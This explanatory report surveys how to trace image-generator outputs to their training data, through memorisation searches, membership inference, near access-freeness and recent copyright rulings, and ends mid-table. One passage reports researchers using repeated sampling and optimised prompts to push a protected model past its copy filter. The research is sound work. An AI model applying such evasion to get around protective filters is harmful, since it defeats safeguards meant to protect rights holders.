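The auditor also can't add up the scores of an artist's images, because removing them together can have a different effect from the sum of removing each one alone. Among the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, removing the 4 leaves the average unchanged and removing the 10 lowers it by 1.5, but removing both lowers it by 2. Image generators are far more complicated than an average, and Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues acknowledge that scoring images one at a time can miss interactions within groups. GUDA and the Shapley estimates avoid this problem by treating each group as a whole, so their tests are more relevant to an artist's complaint.

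### A shortlist or a verdict

The estimates are accurate enough to help an auditor choose what to remove in a retraining test. MUCS took 57 minutes per picture on COCO with one GPU, which would cost about $2 at $2 per GPU-hour. One training run of a generator like PRX would cost about $1,500. An auditor could group the highest-scoring images by artist, add any near-copies, and retrain without the groups that appear most often, using the same controls as in any other retraining test.

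Screening costs more for larger training sets because these methods score every image. If the time measured on CIFAR-10 grew in proportion to the number of training images, screening one picture from a generator trained on a billion images would take about 7,600 GPU-hours, or $15,000, and a larger network would add to that. Lin, Tao and colleagues suggest using similarity search to select 1,000 candidates and scoring only those. This would avoid most of the computation but miss any influential image that does not look like the output.

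A shortlist should probably draw on several methods. Combining MUCS with similarity searches and a comparison of prompts raised MUCS's result on COCO from 0.757 to 0.801 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.897 to 0.713, so an auditor would need to test the combination on their generator first. Adding candidates from each method is safer than averaging the rankings, because a candidate that ranks high on only one list then stays on the shortlist.

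None of these estimates is reliable enough to determine which training data influenced a single output. In the art-style test, GUDA's top style differed from the retrained models' top style for more than half of the pictures. A low score doesn't prove that a training image had no influence either, because the method may have missed that influence or attributed it to copies of the image.

A developer that receives thousands of claims about one generator might still use estimates to divide a payment fund. It could retrain for a random sample of the claims, measure how often the estimates are wrong, and publish the error rate. Contributors could decide whether to accept that rate in return for a cheaper system. If an artist disputed the result for a particular picture, the developer would have to retrain without the artist's work.

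## Can subset retraining show that an output is a memorised copy?

Disputes over a particular picture often begin when someone finds a near-copy of it in a generator's output. Searching for near-copies requires only a generator, its training images and a way to compare pictures, with no retraining. Most of the evidence that image generators memorise comes from such searches.

### Searching for copies

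Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, prompted Stable Diffusion with 9,000 captions from a set of 12 million of its training images, then compared each output with the whole set. They measured similarity with SSCD, a network built to detect copies. About 1.88% of the outputs scored above 0.5 against some training image, and many of these copied an object or a background. None matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt. The true rate is probably higher, because the 12 million images were less than 0.6% of the training data.

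In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) looked for near-exact copies of whole images. They took the captions of the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. Different noise normally gives different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. They compared the flagged pictures with the training data and found copies of 94 training images, then identified 13 more by eye.

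That is one copied training image for every 1.6 million outputs, which is probably the source of the one-in-a-million rate that Dai and Gifford quote. But this average understates how easily the right prompt can produce a copy. For the captions that led to copies, at least 10 of the 500 outputs (2%) were nearly identical.

Duplicates made copying more likely in both studies. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates, although their search favoured such images. Somepalli and colleagues chose captions at random and found that the training images closely matched by outputs had 34.1 copies on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training image. Copying can also happen without duplicates. Carlini and colleagues tested Imagen, a Google generator, on the 500 training images least like the rest and extracted three that had no duplicates. The same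 method extracted none from Stable Diffusion when they tested 10,000 such images.

### More careful tests and newer generators

A search for copies can also produce false positives. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, generated pictures from the captions of 2,365 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had not memorised. They checked whether each picture was more similar to the caption's own image than to random images. This test wrongly identified 596 of the images as memorised. A caption describes its image, so a picture made from it tends to resemble that image even if the generator has not memorised it.

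To correct for this, they compared suspected copies with ordinary images. They used 61 training images from a benchmark of known memorised images, along with prompts that trigger them. They calculated each image's median SSCD similarity to the outputs, and did the same for 300 control captions. With the expected share of false positives limited to 5%, 36 of the 61 images stood out from the controls. Using the highest similarity instead of the median raised this to about 46, because the generator copied some images only occasionally. Most of the copying was of layout. Only 39 of the 1,826 outputs matched a training image at the pixel level, and those 39 copied just five images.

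There is less evidence about newer generators. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that only 39 of 500 known trigger prompts gave Stable Diffusion 3.0 outputs with an SSCD score above 0.3. However, researchers had collected those prompts for older versions, so the newer model may have memorised other images that nobody has looked for. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) found so few verified prompts for another version, SDXL, that it fine-tuned the model on 51 images to create memorised examples. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 can still produce traces of older copies, such as a person in a particular pose. None of these results gives a copying rate for current generators.

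Whole-picture searches may also miss partial copies. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures copying in separate regions of a picture and finds that memorisation is more common than earlier methods suggested.

### What removal adds

A search shows whether an output closely resembles a training image. Retraining without that image and its duplicates shows whether the generator can still produce the resemblance. Together, the two results give four possible verdicts.

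| | Output changes after removal | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | The generator memorised the image. Example: a generator trained on 100 faces reproduces one, but after retraining without it makes a different face. | The removed images were not necessary. Other copies, a common design or chance may explain the likeness. Example: a plain blue sky matches one of many similar photographs. |
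| Not a near-copy | The images influenced the output without being copied. Example: removing Campin's works significantly changed a picture in Dai and Gifford's study. | There is no sign that the removed images mattered. Example: removing Thomas Jones's works left another picture largely unchanged. |

Showing that an output is a memorised copy requires a control, because a copy can disappear by chance when a generator is retrained. Majhi and Bagchi trained two generators on the same 200 images with different random seeds and took 500 samples from each. One copied 128 of the images and the other copied 130, but only 109 were the same. About 15% of the images each generator copied were missing from the other's samples, even though both had trained on all 200. An auditor should retrain several times on the full data and several times without the image, and compare how often the copy appears.

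One changed output after retraining is not enough to show memorisation, since the retrained generator might make the same copy from different noise. Suppose the original generator copies a poster in 10 of 500 samples for a prompt, and the retrained one copies it in none of 500. With 95% confidence, the retrained generator's copying rate for that prompt is below about 0.6%, compared with 2% in the original's samples. This result covers only one training run, so the auditor would still need to repeat the retraining.

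### When a near-copy survives

If the retrained model still produces the near-copy, the auditor can search the remaining training data for matching images. The first search may have missed a crop or a scan, which the auditor should also remove before retraining again.

Subset retraining is harder to interpret when many training images share a design. Online shops, for example, often use the same layout for many products and change only the pattern or colour. Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion 2 on 164 suspected source images of this kind. They found no copies when they compared each output only with the image belonging to its prompt, but 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied at least one of the 164. A generator retrained without one product photograph would probably still reproduce the layout. Retraining without the whole family could show that the generator had memorised the layout, but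 not which photograph it came from.

Simple pictures can match by chance. When Carlini and colleagues searched for copies of CIFAR-10 images using a strict limit on pixel distance, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky, which was not a copy, was 0.06 from its closest training image, but many other skies were about as close. Another output, which was a copy, was 0.07 from its closest match but more than 0.2 from almost every other training image. To separate unusual matches from common ones, the researchers divided the distance to the closest training image by the average distance to the 50 closest.

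Majhi and Bagchi suggest another check for chance that compares the outputs with both training images and similar images the generator never saw. The auditor shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" many times to see how large a difference would arise by chance. Majhi and Bagchi tried this on 24 generators that made almost no copies. A test based on how often the closest real image was a training image was positive for seven of them, while a test that counted near-duplicates was positive for none. Those seven generators depended on their training images without reproducing them.

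### Using random subsets to test for copies

Retraining separately for every suspected copy would take a lot of computation, but using random subsets can reduce it. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated 65,536 images from each. Among these roughly one million outputs, they found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

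The same design can test whether a copy depends on its training image. Suppose eight models trained on an image and eight did not, and copies of it appear in the outputs of five models, all of which trained on it. If training on the image made no difference, the probability of all five being in that group would be

$$\binom{8}{5}\bigg/\binom{16}{5}=\frac{56}{4368}\approx 0.013$$

Such a result is good evidence about one image chosen in advance, but an auditor who tests 1,280 images should expect some by chance. CIFAR-10 also contains duplicate images, which the auditor should include or exclude together.

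Majhi and Bagchi provide direct evidence that what a generator copies depends on its training data. They trained two generators on nearly separate sets of images. Each generator copied images from its own training set, but a test showed no sign that they copied the same ones. This result and the large overlap between generators trained on identical data support using subset retraining to identify copies, at least for small generators that copy often.

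### Membership inference

Carlini and colleagues also used the random halves for membership inference, which means inferring from a model's output whether a particular image was in its training data. The subsampled estimator instead measures how much one image changes the output of models whose training images are known.

Their test, called LiRA, calculates the denoising loss on the image for models that trained on it and models that did not. It fits a normal distribution to each group, with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$. For a new model with loss $\ell^*$ on the image, it computes

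$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\ell^*;\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(\ell^*;\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose the average loss is 0.020 with the image and 0.026 without it, and both standard deviations are 0.002. If a new model has a loss of 0.021, the likelihood ratio is about 20, which means this loss is about 20 times more likely if the model trained on the image than if it did not.

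On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 71% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. At a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other images, averaging the loss over more noise samples and mirrored versions of each image raised the share of training images identified from 7% to 44%.

LiRA detected most training images, while the search for copies found only 2.5% of them, so training on an image can leave a detectable trace even if the generator rarely or never copies it. A positive LiRA result is evidence that the developer trained on a picture, but it does not show that any output copied it. An auditor who has the complete training set can look the picture up instead.

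Membership tests can also mistake a generator's own output for a training image. Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026), in *MGI*, fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on 2,500 photographs and tested a leading membership method. With false positives limited to 1%, the method identified 36% and 32% of the training photographs when distinguishing them from photographs the models had not seen, but none when distinguishing them from the models' own outputs. A generator tends to give high likelihoods to both its training images and its own outputs, so both can get high membership scores.

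Comparison models help only partly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned an autoregressive generator, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, on another generator's outputs. They tried to distinguish those training images from the new generator's own pictures, again allowing 1% false positives. LiRA identified 18% of the training images, while RMIA, another method that uses comparison models, identified 78%. Each method used only five comparison models, and using more might have improved the results.

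Their own method first checks how accurately the generator's image-compression network can reconstruct a picture. Generated pictures have already passed through that network's decoder, so it usually reconstructs them with less error. The method separated nearly all the training photographs from Stable Diffusion's outputs. It also correctly identified 93.5% of 169 images memorised by an autoregressive generator, at a 5% false-positive rate, while the older methods identified at most 3%. The check can distinguish an original from a generated copy, but an auditor still has to retrain without the original to find out whether the generator depended on it.

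### Loss curvature

Sule and colleagues' detector measures how sharply the denoising loss curves when the pixels of an image change:

$$\mathrm{Curv}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left\|\nabla_x^2 L(x;\theta)\right\|_F^2$$

The matrix $\nabla_x^2L$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the expression sums the squares of its entries. High curvature means the loss changes steeply around the image, as it might if the model had fitted that exact picture closely.

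To validate the measure, Sule and colleagues trained six generators on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet pictures, one on 128 celebrity faces and one on 10,240. They generated 10,000 pictures at different stages of training and counted those that were much closer to one training image than to any other. The average curvature on training images rose as copying increased, and began to diverge from the curvature on held-out images at about the point when copying accelerated. The loss on held-out images kept falling, so it did not reveal the copying.

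Curvature did not predict how often a generator copied a particular image, which is what an auditor of one disputed picture needs to know. Sule and colleagues therefore also derived a limit on how much training on an image can change its loss. Once a model has fitted its training data closely, the limit is roughly

$$|\Delta L_i|\;\lesssim\; C+d_i^2\left(\frac{3}{2}\kappa_i+\frac{2\rho}{3}d_i\right)$$

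Here $d_i$ is the distance to the nearest other training image, and $\rho$ limits how quickly curvature can change. The constant $C$ may be large. The curvature $\kappa_i$ comes from a model trained without the image, so using the limit for one disputed image still requires retraining. Because it is an upper limit, a high value does not prove that the image had a large effect.

In the two tests that removed ten memorised images at once, the curvature of the retrained model roughly followed the change in loss for much of training, but stopped doing so when the models were heavily overfitted. Curvature is therefore better for detecting when a whole model has begun to memorise than for settling a claim about one picture.

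### Conditional sensitivity

*Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (Man, Wei and Chen, AAAI 2026) proposes a substitute for retraining that needs the model's weights but not its training data. It defines conditional sensitivity as the largest change in a model's output that can result from adding a given item to the training data or removing it.

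Man and colleagues make their estimate by fine-tuning. They collect several images of the person, building or painting in a disputed picture. They train one copy of the generator to learn these images and another, in the opposite direction, to forget them. They then compare each copy's outputs with the original generator's, using CLIP, a network that represents what a picture shows. Fine-tuning can also alter unrelated pictures, so they divide each similarity by the average similarity for unrelated prompts. The final score depends on the gap between the two copies.

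The test set contained 429 people, buildings and paintings, each labelled as infringed or not infringed according to its source. The average AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen infringed example scores higher than a non-infringed one) was 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.84 for SANA, 0.82 for SDXL and 0.81 for FLUX.1. The method worked moderately well on generators newer than those in most copying studies.

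However, Man and colleagues validated the scores against labels, not against generators retrained without the disputed images. A model might respond strongly to fine-tuning on a famous building because its training data included thousands of photographs of that building. The score could then be high even if the photographer's own picture made no difference. Conditional sensitivity is useful for finding subjects that a generator has already learned, but it cannot identify which images the generator learned them from.

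*Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by looking for unusually large changes during denoising. On known copies, its AUC is above 0.999, and the check adds about 0.01 seconds per image. The method can help an auditor choose which prompts to test by retraining without some of the training images, but it does not identify which images to remove.

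### Why copying is compatible with attribution decay

Dai and Gifford measured attribution decay on ordinary outputs, whereas extraction studies look for prompts that are especially likely to produce copies. If ordinary outputs have an average counterfactual radius of 7, and one output in a million is a copy with a radius of 100, including the copies raises the average to only about 7.0001. But a user who types the right caption might get a copy in one output in 50.

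Somepalli and colleagues found an even stronger trigger. Adding the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a description of some wall art made Stable Diffusion reproduce a particular sofa from its training data about 20% of the time. A random sample of prompts would rarely include that phrase.

The number of samples matters too. Majhi and Bagchi took 500 samples from each of their small CIFAR-10 generators and found 483 copies from the generator trained on 100 images, 103 from the one trained on 500, and none from the one trained on 5,000. Carlini and colleagues trained each of their models on 25,000 images, yet their million samples contained 1,280 different copied images, or about one for every 820 outputs. At that rate, 500 samples would contain fewer than one on average. The two studies used different models and definitions of a copy, but the comparison shows that a generator may still make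 copies even if a small sample contains none.

A memorised picture can have a small radius if its duplicates count as separate training units. Leave-one-out retraining would therefore suit the three unduplicated images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Imagen much better than most of the copies they found in Stable Diffusion. For those copies, an auditor would have to remove the whole group of duplicates and use the prompt that produced the copy.

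## Does "removal changes nothing" mean "no copying" in law?

A developer accused of copying a painting could retrain its generator without the painting and get the same picture as before. Dai told Yavuz that companies could use this result in court to argue that the picture does not infringe. Whether the argument works depends on the legal definition of copying and on which act of copying the claimant complains about.

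### Access, similarity and independent creation

To prove copying in the United States, a copyright owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar, as Cohen explains in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025). Access means a reasonable opportunity to see the work. Copyright protects only original expression, so a painter can own a particular picture of a swimming pool but not the idea of painting pools.

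Copyright law allows independent creation. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes the US Supreme Court's example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Each poem is original and can have its own copyright. The paper also quotes a 1970 appeal ruling about greeting cards, which requires that copying caused the similarity.

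Copying can happen at three points. Developers copy images when they download them for training, the finished model may itself contain copies, and an output may copy a training image. A removal test is mainly relevant to claims about particular outputs. It is no defence to a claim about training, such as the lawsuit reported in Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Evox, a car-photography company, accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 copyrighted photographs without permission. If they did, they copied the photographs, whatever their generators produced afterwards. They might still argue fair use, an exception in US law that permits some unlicensed copying.

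### From an unchanged picture to a legal defence

Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". If removing a work from the training data doesn't change a picture, a model that never had access to that work could have made the picture. They suggest that a company could therefore sell substitutes for copyrighted works and avoid liability, if it had gathered enough data for attribution decay to set in.

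This argument relies on what could have happened instead of what did. A developer that trained on a painting had access to it, and no later experiment changes that. In a passage that Cohen quotes, James Grimmelmann, with Katherine Lee and A. Feder Cooper, made a similar objection to an earlier proposal. They argued that someone who copied from the claimant cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same work from elsewhere.

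Removal tests are more useful as evidence of what caused a similarity. Grimmelmann told MIT that attribution, if it worked, would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. If a near-copy disappears when the original is removed from the training data, allowing for retraining noise, that points to copying, but one that survives may have come from duplicates or derivatives. If a generator can rebuild *A Bigger Splash* from parodies alone, its output still contains Hockney's composition.

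The defence also gets easier to make as a developer trains on more copies of a work, because removing one of several duplicates often changes nothing. A company that trained on five unlicensed copies of a poster would have a better defence than one that trained on a single copy. Dai likewise told Yavuz that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Asked whether the findings excused technology companies, Dai said the matter was "trickier than that", since artists could object collectively.

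Most unattributable pictures probably need no such defence, because they do not closely resemble any protected work. The defence matters only when a picture closely resembles a work and a model retrained without that work still produces the picture. In that case, duplicates or derivatives of the work remaining in the training data are a likely explanation.

The choice of training unit can also mislead in the other direction. Vyas and colleagues argue that the relevant unit in copyright is a single work, because nobody can own a style. They do not consider a picture an infringement if it draws on an artist's whole output but on no particular piece. A test that removes everything by one artist can therefore show that the artist influenced a picture without showing that the picture infringes copyright.

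Gifford thinks companies should have to demonstrate unattributability. Gifford told MIT that companies wanting to claim their outputs are not derivative need to revise their models so that they can show it. Duplicates and derivatives in the training data would weaken that demonstration too.

### Near access-freeness

Grimmelmann and colleagues were criticising an earlier proposal, near access-freeness, which Vyas and colleagues introduced in 2023. It also compares a generator with one trained without the disputed work, but it covers every picture the generator could make and how likely each one is.

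Let $q(y\mid p)$ be the probability that a generator makes picture $y$ from prompt $p$. Let $q_{-C}(y\mid p)$ be the same probability for a "safe" model, trained without access to the copyrighted work $C$. The generator is $k$-near access-free if, for every work, prompt and picture it can make,

$$\log_2\frac{q(y\mid p)}{q_{-C}(y\mid p)}\le k$$

Each extra unit of $k$ allows a picture to be twice as likely as it would be under the safe model. If $V_C$ is the set of all pictures substantially similar to $C$, it follows that

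$$q(V_C\mid p)\le 2^k\,q_{-C}(V_C\mid p)$$

Suppose the safe model would make something similar to $C$ once in a billion tries. With $k=10$, the generator does so at most 1,024 times as often, or about once in a million tries. With $k=30$, the upper limit on the probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Training a safe model for each work would mean leave-one-out retraining again, but Vyas and colleagues need only two models. They split the training set into halves and train $q_1$ on one half and $q_2$ on the other. If each work appears in only one training image, at least one of the models never saw it. They then combine the models by taking the lower of the two probabilities for each picture:

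$$q^*(y\mid p)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid p),\,q_2(y\mid p)\}}{Z(p)}$$

Dividing by $Z(p)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For this combined generator, $k$ is at most $\log_2(1/Z(p))$, which is small when the two models mostly agree.

In this invented example, painting A appears only in the first half of the data and painting B only in the second half. The generators can make only four pictures.

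| Picture | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Lower value | Combined generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting A | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Painting B | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| A new harbour scene | 50% | 40% | 40% | 57.1% |
| A new forest scene | 29.9% | 39.9% | 29.9% | 42.7% |

The lower values add up to 0.701, so $k$ is about 0.51. The combined generator is therefore at most 1.43 times as likely to make either painting as the model that never saw that painting. Each original model copies a painting a fifth of the time, but the combined generator hardly ever does.

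Duplicates can undo this protection. If both halves contained painting A and both models made it 20% of the time, the combined generator would make it at least 20% of the time. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping related images by content or author, so that they all fall in the same half. Alternatively, if a work appears in at most $m$ images, they can split the data into $m+1$ parts, at least one of which must lack it. A picture that appears in 100 near-identical copies could then require 101 models, one for each part.

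Calculating the minimum is difficult for a real image generator, so Vyas and colleagues used a filter in their diffusion experiment. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, about 2% of the total, and kept the copies of each picture in a separate half. They then sampled pictures from a generator trained on all the data and discarded any that were far more likely under that generator than under either half-model. Without the filter, the generator reproduced both pictures. The filter discarded about 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 pictures that passed it was a copy.

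The mathematical guarantee in that experiment looks weak. With $k$ at about 501, it allows the filtered generator to be up to about $2^{501}$ times as likely as a safe model to make a copy. Vyas and colleagues reply that a typical CIFAR-10 picture has a probability of only about $2^{-7680}$, so the limit could still rule out exact copies. That reasoning does not cover substantially similar pictures, which are far more numerous.

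### How a protected generator can still copy

Cohen proves that the combined generator can reproduce a training image exactly. The proof uses a hypothetical training method that also builds a lookup table, which matches a description of each work's unprotected ideas to the work itself. Suppose that only the first half of the data contains a certain painting. Given the painting's description, $q_1$ produces the painting every time, while $q_2$ does so once in a billion times. The lower of the two probabilities is one in a billion for the painting and zero for everything else. Rescaling then raises the painting's probability to 100%.

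This does not contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, which gives no guarantee for that prompt because $k$ is about 30. But the user received a copy after typing only a description that anyone is free to use.

Setting one limit on $k$ for all prompts does not prevent copying. Each output can reveal up to $k$ bits about the training data, and Cohen shows that a user could reconstruct the whole dataset with enough prompts. Even a $k$ below 1 does not prevent this, because the generator could encode each bit as a slight bias in its outputs.

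Cohen's generators are artificial, but Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi attacked a real text-to-image model protected by a similar filter. According to Cohen, sampling repeatedly with a picture's original caption and keeping the closest match raised the chance of copying from 0.40% to 13.64%. With specially optimised prompts, it rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. Cohen considers this good evidence of a weakness, but notes that the filter kept a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so the original guarantee may not apply.

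Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that tests of this kind do not match copyright law. They argue that the tests are too strict, because they restrict lawful uses such as copying public-domain works or borrowing ideas, and too lenient when a work's protected expression appears in many other training images. Cohen accepts both points but considers leniency the worse fault in a method meant to prevent infringement, because it lets copies through, while excessive strictness blocks some lawful pictures.

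### A clean room for training data

Cohen's alternative borrows from clean-room design, which companies have used to make compatible products without copying a competitor's. One team receives a description of what the product must do but never sees the product. Any similarity in the team's design should then come from independent work.

In Cohen's version, the clean room is a counterfactual generator trained without a work $C$ or anything in the dataset that stems from it. Write $s_C$ for this training unit. It would include parodies and photographs that show the work, whoever made them. Cohen calls a user $\beta$-blameless if, for every copyrighted work, their chance of copying it in its clean room is at most $\beta$. The chance must also cover works that the dataset gave no access to in the first place. A training method provides clean-room protection if every such user has at most a chance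 $\kappa$ of copying when they use the real generator:

$$\Pr[\text{copying}\mid D\setminus s_C]\le\beta\ \text{ for every } C\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Pr[\text{copying}\mid D]\le\kappa$$

This condition covers everything a user does, including trying many prompts or describing a work's ideas, so it handles cases that near access-freeness misses. It also excludes users who set out to copy, since someone who pastes in a protected picture and asks the model to reproduce it would copy it in the clean room too.

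Cohen proves that differential privacy can provide this protection. Differentially private training adds randomness so that including or removing one item can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The proof also requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. Such a dataset could include the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. With $N$ copyrighted works represented in the data, the chance of copying is at most

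$$\kappa=(e^\varepsilon N+1)\beta+N\delta$$

For 10,000 works, $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=0$ and a clean-room risk of one in a million, the limit is about 2.7%. For 200,000 works and $\varepsilon=5$, it is above 100% and so offers no protection. For those larger values, Cohen suggests that a casual user who accepts a 10% risk needs a clean-room risk of about one in a million, but the formula gives about three in a billion.

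The data requirement is an even bigger obstacle. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and calls one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch "hopeless". Cohen also proposes a simpler rule, under which the developer pays for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could determine that by examining the data, without retraining.

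The clean-room definition gives a legal reason for a retraining audit to remove a work's copies and derivatives together. The two sides may still disagree about what derives from the work, and software cannot make that legal judgement.

### What courts have decided

In November 2025, Getty Images, a stock-photo company, lost most of its case against Stability AI in England. It had accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty dropped its training claim because there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts. The remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

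Getty accepted that the model stores no copies of Getty's pictures. It relied on a rule that covers articles whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. That counterfactual is about where the training took place, so no one had to ask what the model would have produced without Getty's pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that a model can be an article even though it is intangible, but that something which has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy. She held this even though she accepted that training on copyrighted works had altered the model, as the law firm Wiggin (2025) reports, so proof that Getty's pictures had influenced it would not have been enough.

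Critics of the ruling mainly object that models can memorise training images, according to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a legal blog post that supports the judge. Carlini and colleagues had extracted near-copies from Stable Diffusion two years earlier, but because of Getty's concession, the parties did not contest whether the model stored any of Getty's pictures. Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to find Stability AI liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

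Getty won part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with Getty or iStock watermarks. Stability AI argued that its users were responsible for the watermarks, but Wiggin reports that the judge considered Stability AI the only party with meaningful control over them. Removing any single watermarked photograph from the training data would probably have changed nothing. This did not affect the claim, which concerned the marks on the outputs and not which photograph they came from.

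In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics in ChatGPT, the Munich Regional Court took a different view of memorisation. It held on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by keeping memorised lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in outputs. The court inferred copying without a retrained model, because the lyrics were known to be in the training data and it reasoned that they were too long and complex for the outputs to match them by chance. This was a first-instance decision about text, so it is only a partial guide to how courts will treat pictures.

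American courts have made less progress on image generators. In *Andersen v Stability AI*, artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others over training on their work. In August 2024, a federal judge in California allowed their main copyright claims to proceed. At that stage the judge had to assume the artists' factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the generators contain or produce copies.

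Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. The studios object both to the training and to outputs that show their characters. Leave-one-out retraining would be a particularly poor test of these claims, because it removes only one image and a character can appear in thousands of training images.

The EU's highest court may soon clarify who is liable for outputs. In November 2026, one of its advisers suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such opinions do not bind the court.

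### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet the copyright duty. Developers who sign it agree not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls when collecting web data, and to respect machine-readable requests not to use a site's content. They also agree to take reasonable steps to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content, to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, and to give rights holders a way to complain.

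The code does not require developers to trace an output to particular training images or to test what a model would have produced without them. A developer could use counterfactual retraining to investigate a complaint, but it would still have to prevent infringing copies even if removing the images left the output unchanged.

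## Can it trace harmful outputs to the data behind them?

Copyright disputes usually concern one picture and one work. Complaints about harmful content are more often about a whole kind of output, such as violent or sexual imagery or pictures of a real person, and they blame a whole kind of training data. The auditor therefore removes every training image in the suspected category, retrains, and measures how often each generator makes harmful pictures. For a set of prompts $\pi$ and a classifier $J$ that returns 1 for a harmful picture, the effect of removing category $s$ is

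$$\Delta_s=q(\theta_D)-q(\theta_{D\setminus s}),\qquad q(\theta)=\Pr_{p\sim\pi,\;y\sim\theta(p)}\left[J(y)=1\right]$$

where $y\sim\theta(p)$ is a picture that the model with parameters $\theta$ makes from prompt $p$. This is leave-group-out retraining with a rate as its output.

The evidence comes almost entirely from retraining. In *Efficient Global Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Lu, Lin and Lee say that one purpose of more efficient methods is to find the sources of harmful content, but their experiment measured image quality on CIFAR-10. Murata and colleagues tested GUDA, their unlearning method for groups, on object classes and art styles.

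### Filtering for DALL-E 2

OpenAI reported an early comparison in 2022, after filtering graphic violence and sexual content out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of them harmless, because OpenAI preferred false alarms to misses. To check the filters, it trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When asked for explicit or graphic content, the filtered model generally produced less of it, but OpenAI gave no rates.

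The filters also changed who appeared in the pictures. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered one drew almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers might themselves be biased. It corrected for this by giving each remaining image $x$ a weight in the training loss:

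$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

The probabilities come from a classifier that predicts whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. If a kind of image is four times as common in the unfiltered data, each remaining example counts four times. Weighting brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original values. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI later loosened its filters, partly to reduce bias against generating women.

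An auditor could use the same weights as a control. If a filter removes many pictures of women, harmful outputs may become rarer partly because the generator draws fewer women. Quality filters can cause similar shifts. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that one standard filter excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

OpenAI also tested deduplication. It generated pictures from 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred copies of training images, all of which had many near-duplicates in the data. Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. When OpenAI repeated the search after retraining, it found no copies. Human judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

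### How much do unsafe images contribute?

Friedrich and colleagues measured the rates that OpenAI left out. They tested the effect of removing the 96,000 images that a classifier had labelled unsafe, and also varied the share of such images and the size of the training set. Each model generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, prompts seeking them | Unsafe outputs, ordinary prompts | Unsafe outputs, all prompts |
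|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 16.6% |
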